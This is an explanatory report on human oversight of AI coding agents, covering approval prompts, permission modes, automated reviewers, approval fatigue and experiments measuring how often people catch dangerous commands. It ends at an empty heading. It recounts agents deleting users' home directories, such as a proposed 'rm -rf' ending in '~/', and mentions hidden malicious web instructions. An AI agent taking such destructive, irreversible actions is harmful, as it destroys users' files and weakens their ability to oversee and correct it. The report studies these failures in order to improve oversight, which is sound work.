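# Human Oversight of AI: Can It Be Added On, or Must It Be Designed Around Human Attention?

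## The two views and the terms they use

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Hospitals, police forces and software companies use some form of it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some developers and lawmakers treat oversight as something that can be added to a finished system by giving a person the chance to approve, correct or stop its actions. Critics reply that this does little unless the system, the task and the organisation all suit what people can notice and judge.

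Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up an old project. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a file system or a browser. The agent concludes that three folders can be deleted and proposes the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, then shows the command, notes that it requires approval, and asks whether to proceed. According to Anthropic's documentation, the possible answers include yes, yes without asking again for commands of that kind, and no. A message like this, which halts an agent until a person allows or refuses its next action, is called an approval prompt. The programmer sees three familiar folder names and selects yes. But the fourth item, `~/`, means the programmer's entire home directory, so the command deletes that too.

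The command is real. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, published it after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. His quotation doesn't show whether the user saw a prompt, so the click on yes is an assumption. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one similar case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and wiped the user's home directory instead.

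### The add-on view

The best case for simply adding a person begins with the programmer, who knows what the clean-up was for, which folders matter, and what would be a disaster. The agent lacks this knowledge, and instructions written in advance can't convey all of it. A model can also misread or ignore the instructions it gets. A person reviewing the proposed action can compare it directly with the intention.

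The programmer can also veto the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the surrounding program enforces the permission rules, not the model. So an agent that has misunderstood its task or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page still cannot run a command the programmer has refused.

The arrangement fits almost any system. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, describes a "configurable, drop-in way to add human oversight". Developers can add it without retraining the model, understanding its inner workings or foreseeing every mistake. The last advantage is important because agents are useful for their ability to work out their own steps, and no test before release can cover all the steps they might take. Someone or something therefore has to judge the actions as they come up, a premise that critics of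 the add-on view also accept.

The view appears more in products than in papers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of how agents should ration their requests for approval, calls the human approval gate the de facto safety response across agent frameworks. But such a gate doesn't necessarily reflect a theory of human attention. The Strands developers, for example, promise to save other programmers some work but make no promise about how well the person at the prompt will review.

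### The design view

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the sharpest statement of the opposing view, that human oversight is "far from being a simple add-on for safety". The paper starts from the two jobs that an agent gives its user. A programmer who wants a tidy project must also act as its safety inspector. The second job requires knowing the task, following the agent's plan across many steps, judging each step and having some idea of its possible consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. People under that load take shortcuts, such as assuming that fluent text is correct or that the agent will do what its plan describes.

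The paper then argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is its slogan. People keep their judgement sharp by doing the work, and an agent takes that work away. Mitchell and colleagues borrow the point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The situations where a person most needs to step in are rare and difficult, and the person is out of practice when they arise.

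Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers build pauses and displays that make a person think at the right moments, and that deployers provide breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Developers are the organisations that build AI systems, and deployers are those that put them to use. In response to the objection that better tools would solve the problem, they argue that such tools are necessary, but that no screen layout is enough for a reviewer who is at the end of a very long session or does not know the subject.

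This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and its slogan is broader than some of the research behind it. Much of that research is about people who use AI to get work done. Applying those findings to overseers is reasonable for a coding agent, because the user and the overseer are the same person. The claim needs separate evidence for an inspector in a control room who never used the system as a helper.

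A milder version of the design view makes no claim about decay, so someone could accept it and still doubt that overseeing wears people out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes this view. Its checklist for public bodies (EDPS, 2026) states that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how people design it and carry it out. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study with tutors, lists what it depends on: what overseers can know about the system, what they can change, whether they can keep their attention on the task, and what motivates them.

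Agent makers also concede part of the argument. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity say a core weakness is that users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving without looking.

### What counts as human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful working definition of human oversight. Twenty researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law wrote the paper after a week-long seminar in 2025. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. It is often distributed across an organisation. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law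 requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

For oversight to be "deliberate", an organisation has to assign it to named people, train them for it and give them a place in its structure. The programmer's oversight in the example was not deliberate, because the programmer became the overseer just by starting the software.

"Distributed" means that the person at the screen is rarely the only overseer. Gaube and colleagues separate three layers of oversight, all of which are present in a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, in real time. A system designer watches for a slow loss of accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to insist on that retraining. An overseer who can't handle a problem can pass it to another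 layer.

To "monitor" a system is to keep comparing what it does with some standard, such as a performance threshold, a legal rule or a professional norm. Monitoring can fail because the relevant sign never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer misses it or misjudges what it means. In the deletion case, the sign was present as two characters at the end of a line.

An overseer may "intervene" by rejecting or correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision upwards, or sending a system back for redesign. Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it, a condition that matters later for questions of blame.

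"Effective" oversight can mean three things, each harder to achieve than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot a bad output while the system still appears to be working normally. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to overrule the bad outputs and accept the good ones.

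In this report, human oversight means people monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm, whether they do it well or badly. An overseer is anyone with that job, including a user who has it by default. This meaning is broad because a strict requirement that oversight be deliberate would exclude an untrained user at a prompt, which would settle the dispute by definition.

### Three questions in one dispute

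Much of the debate conflates three questions: whether developers can add a control to a finished system, whether having a person present makes the system safer, and whether human review works better than the alternatives.

A control can usually be added late. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the guide to another toolkit for agents, describes one that takes little to add and leaves the model unchanged. A layer of code between the model and its tools compares each proposed action with a policy. If the policy requires review, the code saves the state of the work and pauses it so that a person can approve, edit or reject the action.

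Adding oversight late limits what the person sees. Zhong and colleagues point out that approval prompts show the text of a command but not its effect on the files. A command to build a program looks the same whether or not a compromised component will read the user's login keys during the build. Yet their own remedy, a layer that runs beneath existing agents, is also a late addition. It holds back every change to the files and shows the person what has changed before any of it becomes permanent. Although this layer is a retrofit, it shares the aim of the design view because it starts from what a person needs to know in order to decide. So when a control is added cannot be the real difference between the two views. Mitchell and colleagues do complain of "governance add-ons" that come after development, but several of their own proposals, such as rest breaks and rotation, also come after development.

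The design view has the stronger argument, however, on whether a human's presence is enough. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use an AI tool to draw up treatment plans. One uses the plans as they are, and the other has doctors review them. Patients will probably trust the second hospital more. But a doctor's approval does not in itself improve a plan, and the extra trust is misplaced if the doctors cannot tell a bad plan from a good one or have no authority to change it.

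The answer can consistently be yes about fitting and no about presence. The programmer's prompt was easy to add. It appeared when it should have, showed the right command, and would have blocked that command if the programmer had refused. Assuming the programmer pressed yes, the command still deleted the home directory.

The comparison with alternatives is harder, and the DocBot example is useful again. In-Mind supposes that DocBot is right in 90% of cases and human doctors in 80%. Out of 100 patients, DocBot would then give ten a wrong plan. If a reviewing doctor overturns six of those ten plans and nine of the 90 correct ones, and each reversal turns a wrong plan into a right one or a right plan into a wrong one, the hospital ends up with 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 correct plans. That is more than the 80 that doctors would get right alone, but fewer than DocBot's 90.

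Three terms describe those invented numbers. The base rate (*b*) is the share of reviewed items that are harmful or wrong, here 10%. The catch rate (*c*) is the share of those items that the reviewer stops, here 60%. The false alarm rate (*f*) is the share of good items that the reviewer stops, here 10%. Review increases the number of correct results only if *bc* is greater than (1 − *b*)*f*, so at a base rate of 10%, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong plan as a right one.

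The sum treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. Refusing a harmless deletion takes a few seconds of the programmer's time, while allowing the harmful one destroys years of files. Even a mediocre reviewer may well be worth having in that case, unless a backup or an undo button would give the same protection without using anyone's attention. Someone can therefore doubt that a reviewer's presence is enough and still want a reviewer there.

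Two other positions emerge from this comparison. In the first, an automated reviewer does most of the review. This is a model or program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, as Claude Code's "auto mode" does. In the second, institutions are responsible for whether oversight works, rather than the individual at the screen.

### Words for the overseer's place and state of mind

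A human in the loop takes part in the system's operation by checking outputs, giving feedback or making decisions. Answering an approval prompt is the plainest example. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the human is there to prevent accidents; the debate over autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where the human supplies training data. One click on an agent's prompt can serve all three purposes.

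A human on the loop watches while the system runs and can step in, but the system does not wait for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant role, over the loop, in which people see harm to individuals only late. It recommends combining the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and over-the-loop roles according to the stakes. It also argues that a human in the loop cannot approve each action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task.

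Four further terms describe what goes wrong, or has to go right, in the overseer's head:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to miss what it fails to report.
- Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts.
- The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's ability to notice rare events as a watch goes on.
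- Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to follow.

Any of these problems could lead a programmer to miss the same tilde. A programmer may approve the command because the agent is usually right, which is automation bias, or because it is the two-hundredth prompt of the day, which is approval fatigue. The vigilance decrement can set in without any prompts, for instance when someone has watched a quiet screen for hours. A programmer without situation awareness may read the whole line carefully and still not know which folder the agent is working in. The distinctions matter because fewer prompts might reduce fatigue but do nothing for a reviewer who trusts the agent too much.

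This report also uses two terms for ways to deal with such failures. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think about a case before accepting the system's answer, such as having a doctor write down a diagnosis before DocBot's appears. A seeded error is a known mistake that someone plants among real items to see whether the overseer catches it.

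## How developers add oversight today, and why

Claude Code gives programmers several ways to supervise it, the most visible of which is the approval prompt. Other controls determine which actions trigger a prompt, let the programmer approve a whole plan at once, or stop work that has already begun.

### What the user can approve, skip or stop

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files and run a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking permission. It must ask before it edits a file, runs tests or executes most other commands. If the programmer tells it not to ask again, it adds the action to a list of pre-approved actions. An organisation can also write such a list for all its staff. Anthropic describes these lists as "prompt fatigue mitigation". Deny rules, which forbid an action, apply in every mode.

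Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which differ in how much the agent may do before it has to ask.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only | Sensitive work, or reviewing every action |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Code that the programmer is reviewing anyway |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated reviewer allows | Exploring a project before changing it |
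| Auto | Everything, subject to an automated reviewer's checks | Long tasks with fewer prompts |
| Don't ask | Only pre-approved tools; Claude Code refuses the rest | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

No mode, however permissive, automatically approves a recognised attempt to delete a critical location such as the home directory, even if a general rule allows deletions. The command in the clean-up example, which ends in `~/`, looks like the kind of mistake this restriction is meant to prevent. According to Anthropic, users can turn off the approval prompt for these deletions in the mode that bypasses permissions.

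With plan approval, the programmer decides earlier. The agent explores the project and writes a plan, but it normally can't edit the source code until the programmer accepts the plan. The programmer can rewrite the plan in a text editor, send it back, or accept it and still review each edit. The programmer can also accept the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode. That single approval then covers all later steps, including any that weren't in the plan, and an automated reviewer takes the programmer's place.

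Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Unlike with a prompt, the agent keeps working until the user notices a reason to step in.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines approval prompts with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. Under one common setting, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks the user only when it needs to go beyond it. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is optional. Without it, Manual mode asks the user before the agent's file tools leave the project folder, but Anthropic warns that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Keeping the agent inside the folder then depends on the user's decisions rather than on the operating system.

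The lightest control is a notice, such as a chat service's warning that the system can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. Mitchell and colleagues found similar instructions to "audit", "review" and "double-check" across industry guidelines and interfaces. An older version of Anthropic's security documentation was blunter: "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." A notice takes almost no work to add and doesn't limit what the system can do.

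### Approval as a ready-made part

Developers who build their own agents can use a ready-made approval step. The Strands Agents component checks whether an action is on an allowed list, then whether it counts as trusted, and sends only the remaining actions to a person. LangChain's version also lets the person reply directly when the agent has used a tool to ask the user a question.

With Anthropic's kit for building agents, developers design their own approval screen and supply a function that Claude Code calls when an action needs a decision. Claude Code applies rules and permission modes first, however, and according to Anthropic it can approve an action in auto, plan or bypass mode before the developer's function runs. A developer could therefore build a careful approval screen but choose a permissive mode in which users hardly ever see it. Anyone judging such a product needs to know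 whether it has an approval feature and which actions reach the user.

The closest thing to a shared norm is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools such as databases. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that, for safety and security, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who has "the ability to deny tool invocations". Model Context Protocol (2024) had the same wording, so the norm has lasted through nearly two years of rapid change in agents.

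In technical standards, a capitalized MUST marks a requirement, and a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason. Under the 2026 text, a server MUST validate the inputs to its tools and control access to them. A human check is only a SHOULD, and the same page "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". An application with no human check can therefore still conform.

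The standard's recommendations are sensible. Applications should show which tools the model can reach, signal when it uses one, and show the user what it is about to send, so that the user may spot private data leaving. Developers should also present confirmation prompts "to ensure a human is in the loop". That phrase reflects the view that oversight can be added on, but a prompt ensures only that somebody had the chance to look. The standard sets a stricter rule for tools. Software must treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. An approval prompt that only repeats an untrusted description gives the overseer little reliable information.

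### Why ask a person at all

Developers ask the user partly because the user knows what the work is for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives this some support. The company had its model sort 500,000 times people interrupted Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. When the agent stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

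People evidently have information the agent needs, but much of it concerns their goals and circumstances, while an approval prompt usually requires them to judge whether a particular command should run. A programmer can know exactly which folders matter but not what a build script will do to them. Users' knowledge of what they want is therefore a better reason to have them approve plans and answer clarifying questions than to have them approve every command.

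Another reason developers add oversight is that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that testing behaviour over many steps costs so much more than testing single answers that most deployers can't afford reliable coverage. These are good reasons to check actions as they come up, but they don't show that a person has to do the checking, because sandboxes, deny rules and automated reviewers also work while the agent runs. Developers can foresee some disasters, which is why home directories have special protection. The argument for a human is strongest when the harm depends on facts outside the computer, such as whether a client has agreed to receive the email the agent is about to send.

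Then there is accountability. If a named person approved an action, the organisation knows whom to ask about it. OpenAI uses Codex's logs in this way. When a security alert comes in, an AI system examines the original request, the agent's tool use and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. Such a record helps investigators reconstruct what happened. But it can't tell them whether the programmer studied the command or pressed yes by reflex. Accountability is weak as a justification on its own, because a useless approval step can still shift the blame to whoever was at the keyboard. (Who is legally responsible is a further question.)

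### Why ask less often

Permission prompts take time, and users find ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the manual default as "purposefully conservative" but acknowledges that it stops people from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers therefore switch off permission checks altogether, and Anthropic presents auto mode as a middle path for them. OpenAI makes a similar case for its automated reviewer. Codex sessions that use it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

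People probably bypass a control that keeps interrupting them, and a less demanding check is better than none. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of developers who bypass the checks. The less demanding check may not be an improvement for users who would have read the prompts, or where an employer can forbid the bypass and pay for the time that review takes. The 200-fold reduction is in how often users are interrupted, and doesn't by itself show how many harmful actions get through.

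A related argument treats approval prompts as a cautious default while models improve. In Manual mode, a command that matches no rule needs approval, so the user can stop an unfamiliar command before it causes an accident. This is useful in a new product whose mistakes nobody has catalogued yet. The default also applies to people who never open the settings.

But this argument weakens as the agent gets better, and ordinary prompts become harder to justify even if the reviewer is as good as before. With 10% of its plans wrong, DocBot needed a reviewer more than nine times as likely to stop a wrong plan as a right one. If only 1% were wrong, the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely. Prompts for catastrophic actions can still be justified, because losing a home directory is much worse than a needless refusal and this calculation weights the two equally. Anthropic's current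 settings fit this distinction, since auto mode is now the usual starting mode but the protection for critical locations remains.

Anthropic also argues that people were already more cautious than they needed to be with its models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could have handled more autonomy than users gave them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

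These figures are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. Turn length also depends on the task and on how fast the model works. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January. Claude itself judged which internal tasks had succeeded, and an agent can succeed at a task while doing something unsafe along the way.

### Watching instead of approving

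The most ambitious defence of current practice is that oversight doesn't require approving each step. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". On this view, a programmer who watches the agent run, ready to stop it, may be a better overseer than one who answers every approval prompt.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full auto-approval (no manual approval) more often, and they also interrupt more often. Among users who signed up after 19 September 2025, Anthropic found that those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

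Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They may also direct their attention better. Someone who has watched hundreds of sessions could ignore forty routine edits but check the agent's work when it starts changing a configuration file.

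Growing trust could produce the same two curves. A programmer who sees every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but after turning the prompts off, they can only interrupt. So interruptions may rise simply because they replace refusals. In a hypothetical example, new users refuse an action in 10% of turns and interrupt in another 5%, while experienced users refuse in 1% and interrupt in another 9%. Interruptions nearly double, but the share of turns in which users step in at all falls from 15% to 10%. The experienced users would be supervising less, though someone looking only at the interruption rate would conclude they were supervising more.

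The reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either. After missing context and corrections, the next most common reason was that the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Less often, users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or had changed their requirements (5%). Someone who interrupts a slow agent is paying attention to its progress. None of the five reasons is specifically about danger, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

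Anthropic itself raises several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action, so part of the change may just be people changing the settings to suit themselves. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the result before releasing it. People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start than those who gave up after 20. Auto-approval is also measured as a share of sessions and interruption as a share of turns, so the extra interruptions need not come from the auto-approved sessions.

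Data from Anthropic's public interface for developers are less encouraging. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic sees the same shift here from approving each step to monitoring, since approval becomes impractical as the steps multiply. But the data show only that involvement falls, not that monitoring increases to compensate. Across all tasks, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million.

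To tell whether experienced users direct their attention better or just trust the agent more, Anthropic would have to compare interruptions in auto-approved sessions with those in manual ones, and know which actions should have been stopped. If experienced users direct their attention better, then on tasks of similar difficulty they should catch at least as large a share of serious errors as new users do, with a lower false alarm rate, and step in before the damage is done. If they just trust the agent more, they should catch a smaller share or interrupt too late.

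Randomly assigning new users to different starting modes would separate the effect of experience from that of the default. The switch to auto mode as the usual starting point allows a rougher test. If beginners who never saw the old prompts also interrupt in around 9% of turns, experience was probably not the main cause. Trust and skill may well grow together, and more trust is reasonable if the agent has proved reliable. The worry is that users who come to trust an agent over hundreds of harmless edits will also trust it with the rare command that can wipe a disk.

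Anthropic argues from the study that requiring a human to approve every action will create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that lawmakers should look at whether people can effectively monitor and intervene. The first claim is reasonable, since users plainly drift away from approving every action. But the study doesn't show that monitoring protects people as well as approval did, and it gives no reason to reject compulsory approval for a few dangerous actions. Anthropic also sells the agent whose approval prompts are at issue, and because it holds the data, outsiders can't easily check its interpretation.

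### Who has to do the checking

Mitchell and colleagues see a deeper problem in how developers define success. They argue that agent development largely measures speed, accuracy and throughput, and treats human oversight as separate from the quality of the system. Oversight should be a joint effort by developers, deployers and users, but the burden falls almost entirely on users, who are told to review and double-check while the means to do so are "virtually absent". Even guidance from companies that discuss the human's role, such as Amazon's cloud division AWS and the software company Salesforce, leaves out how people behave over a long session.

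"Virtually absent" overstates the case for the coding agents described here. A sandbox protects a user who approves the wrong action inside it, and an editable plan gives the user something more meaningful to judge than a line of code. Anthropic's advice to product developers is also close to Mitchell and colleagues' view. Anthropic tells them that oversight takes more than "putting a human in the approval chain", and recommends trustworthy visibility into what agents are doing and simple ways to redirect them.

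The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Turn lengths, auto-approval rates and interruption rates measure how people use an agent, and OpenAI's 200-fold figure measures how rarely the agent bothers them. None of these numbers measures how often users catch harmful actions. A team that tracked only these numbers could make the product faster and more pleasant without noticing that its users were getting worse at spotting such actions.

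The burden is also heaviest for someone working alone. In a company, administrators can write deny rules for every programmer, restrict which outside tools the agent may use and turn auto mode off, so fewer dangerous decisions depend on the individual programmer. A freelancer has most of the same settings, but must know they exist, work out which ones matter and also review the commands.

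## How much an approval prompt catches

Counting the harmful actions a user fails to stop is harder than measuring how long an agent works alone or how often its user interrupts it, because someone first has to know which actions were harmful. Approval is a detection task in which the user sees a long run of requests, most of them harmless, and tries to pick out the few that aren't.

### The arithmetic of review

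The three rates from the DocBot example, base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, describe this task too. Over *N* requests, the reviewer

- lets through *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*) harmful actions, and
- stops *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* harmless ones.

If a hypothetical company's coding agents make 50,000 requests a year and 1 in 500 is dangerous, its programmers face 100 dangerous requests and 49,900 harmless ones. If they catch 90% of the dangerous requests, 10 get through. If they also refuse 1% of the harmless ones, they block 499, more than five for every dangerous request they catch. When dangerous requests are this rare, most of the requests that even very good reviewers refuse will be harmless.

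Reviewing 50,000 prompts at ten seconds each also takes about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The company spends those hours whether its programmers catch every dangerous request or none, so the value of the prompts depends heavily on *c*.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly measures how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

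The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
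| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the person or the machine had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person adds about half a percentage point to the share the machine blocks alone.

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their own catch rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. A person who tends to miss the same things as the machine is a weak second check.

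The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, which resembles the vigilance decrement psychologists find when people keep watch for a long time. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts by then. If the fastest clickers reached 50 prompts soonest, the late group would contain more careless people and catch fewer dangerous commands even if nobody had tired. Placing the dangerous prompt at random within a fixed number of prompts would rule this out.

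For the invented company, a catch rate of 13.6% means that about 86 of the 100 dangerous requests get through each year. At 5%, 95 get through, and at auto mode's 89%, 11 do. At 13.6%, the company's programmers spend about ten hours on review for each dangerous request they stop. The worst reviewers, who click by reflex, probably take the least time, much less than ten seconds per request.

Adding those same programmers to auto mode would stop roughly 0.6 more dangerous requests a year. If they still reviewed every request for ten seconds, each extra catch would take over 240 hours. This assumes they review as the testers did. They might be much more effective if their company showed them only a handful of requests.

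### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's usage data seem consistent with the experiment. In March 2026, users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, they accepted 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving prompts reflexively.

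The inference is weak, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything. In the invented company, a perfect reviewer approves the 49,900 harmless requests and refuses the 100 dangerous ones, for an approval rate of 99.8%. That is only 0.2 percentage points lower than the rate for a reviewer who approves every request without reading it.

An approval rate of 97% would mean 1,500 refusals a year in that company. At least 1,400 of those would be of harmless requests, and the rest could include all of the dangerous requests or none. So the number of refusals can't show whether people are catching dangerous requests. They may be refusing for other reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong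 direction, and only 34% said because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. The second figure shows that they are willing to say no. But a plan contains many more choices to disagree with than a command to list a folder, and a safe plan may still not be what the programmer wanted. The 39% fits the idea that people review best when the question is about their own goals. To show that they pay more attention to plans, Anthropic would need to know the catch rates, meaning the share of bad plans and the share of bad commands that users reject.

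The agent may have improved between March and August, or the mix of actions that trigger a prompt may have changed, so the rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became careless. Two programmers who are equally attentive can also have different approval rates if one has pre-approved the routine commands and sees prompts only for the awkward ones.

A study of code review shows how much more evidence it takes to make the case for inattention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project's code, from AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The researchers checked for other explanations and found that the typical pull request had not become smaller, that the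 rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, and that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most.

Yu and colleagues lean towards the explanation that repeated exposure dulled the reviewers' attention (habituation), but they concede that they did not directly measure the code's quality. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, because it has fewer problems to comment on. Even with all these checks, the study doesn't show how many bad changes the reviewers missed.

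### What programmers say they do

Programmers say their attention varies from one request to the next. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

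If that is true, many quick approvals are sensible, even if they make the approval rate look bad. However, Anthropic's testers also faced a clearly dangerous command, and 86% of them approved it. They were different people in a different setting, but people may overestimate how reliably they notice the requests they mean to check.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review doesn't protect against a command that reads a password file, because the command's effect never appears in the code.

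Developers who knew of the danger weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey shows only a correlation, so it doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that warning people about past accidents will make them read their prompts.

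### The prompts that never appear

An approval prompt can't catch anything if the user's settings keep it from appearing. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% pre-approve interpreters such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent gives them. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run nearly anything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

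Other users remove the prompts more directly. About 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These settings lower the overall catch rate. If a share *s* of dangerous actions never triggers a prompt, the person catches only (1 − *s*) × *c* of the total. Suppose a quarter of the invented company's dangerous requests came in sessions without prompts. With *c* at 13.6%, the programmers would stop about 10 of the 100 rather than 14. The real loss could be larger or smaller, since nobody knows whether bypassed sessions contain more than their share of dangerous actions. People may also use bypass mode mainly inside isolated machines, where dangerous actions do less harm.

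Zhong and colleagues collected 290 cases of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt gave too little information in 31. The collection can't show how often prompts catch bad commands, because nobody reports the ones they refuse. But it does suggest that better prompts wouldn't have helped many of these users, who had stopped seeing prompts.

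### Do other experiments find the same?

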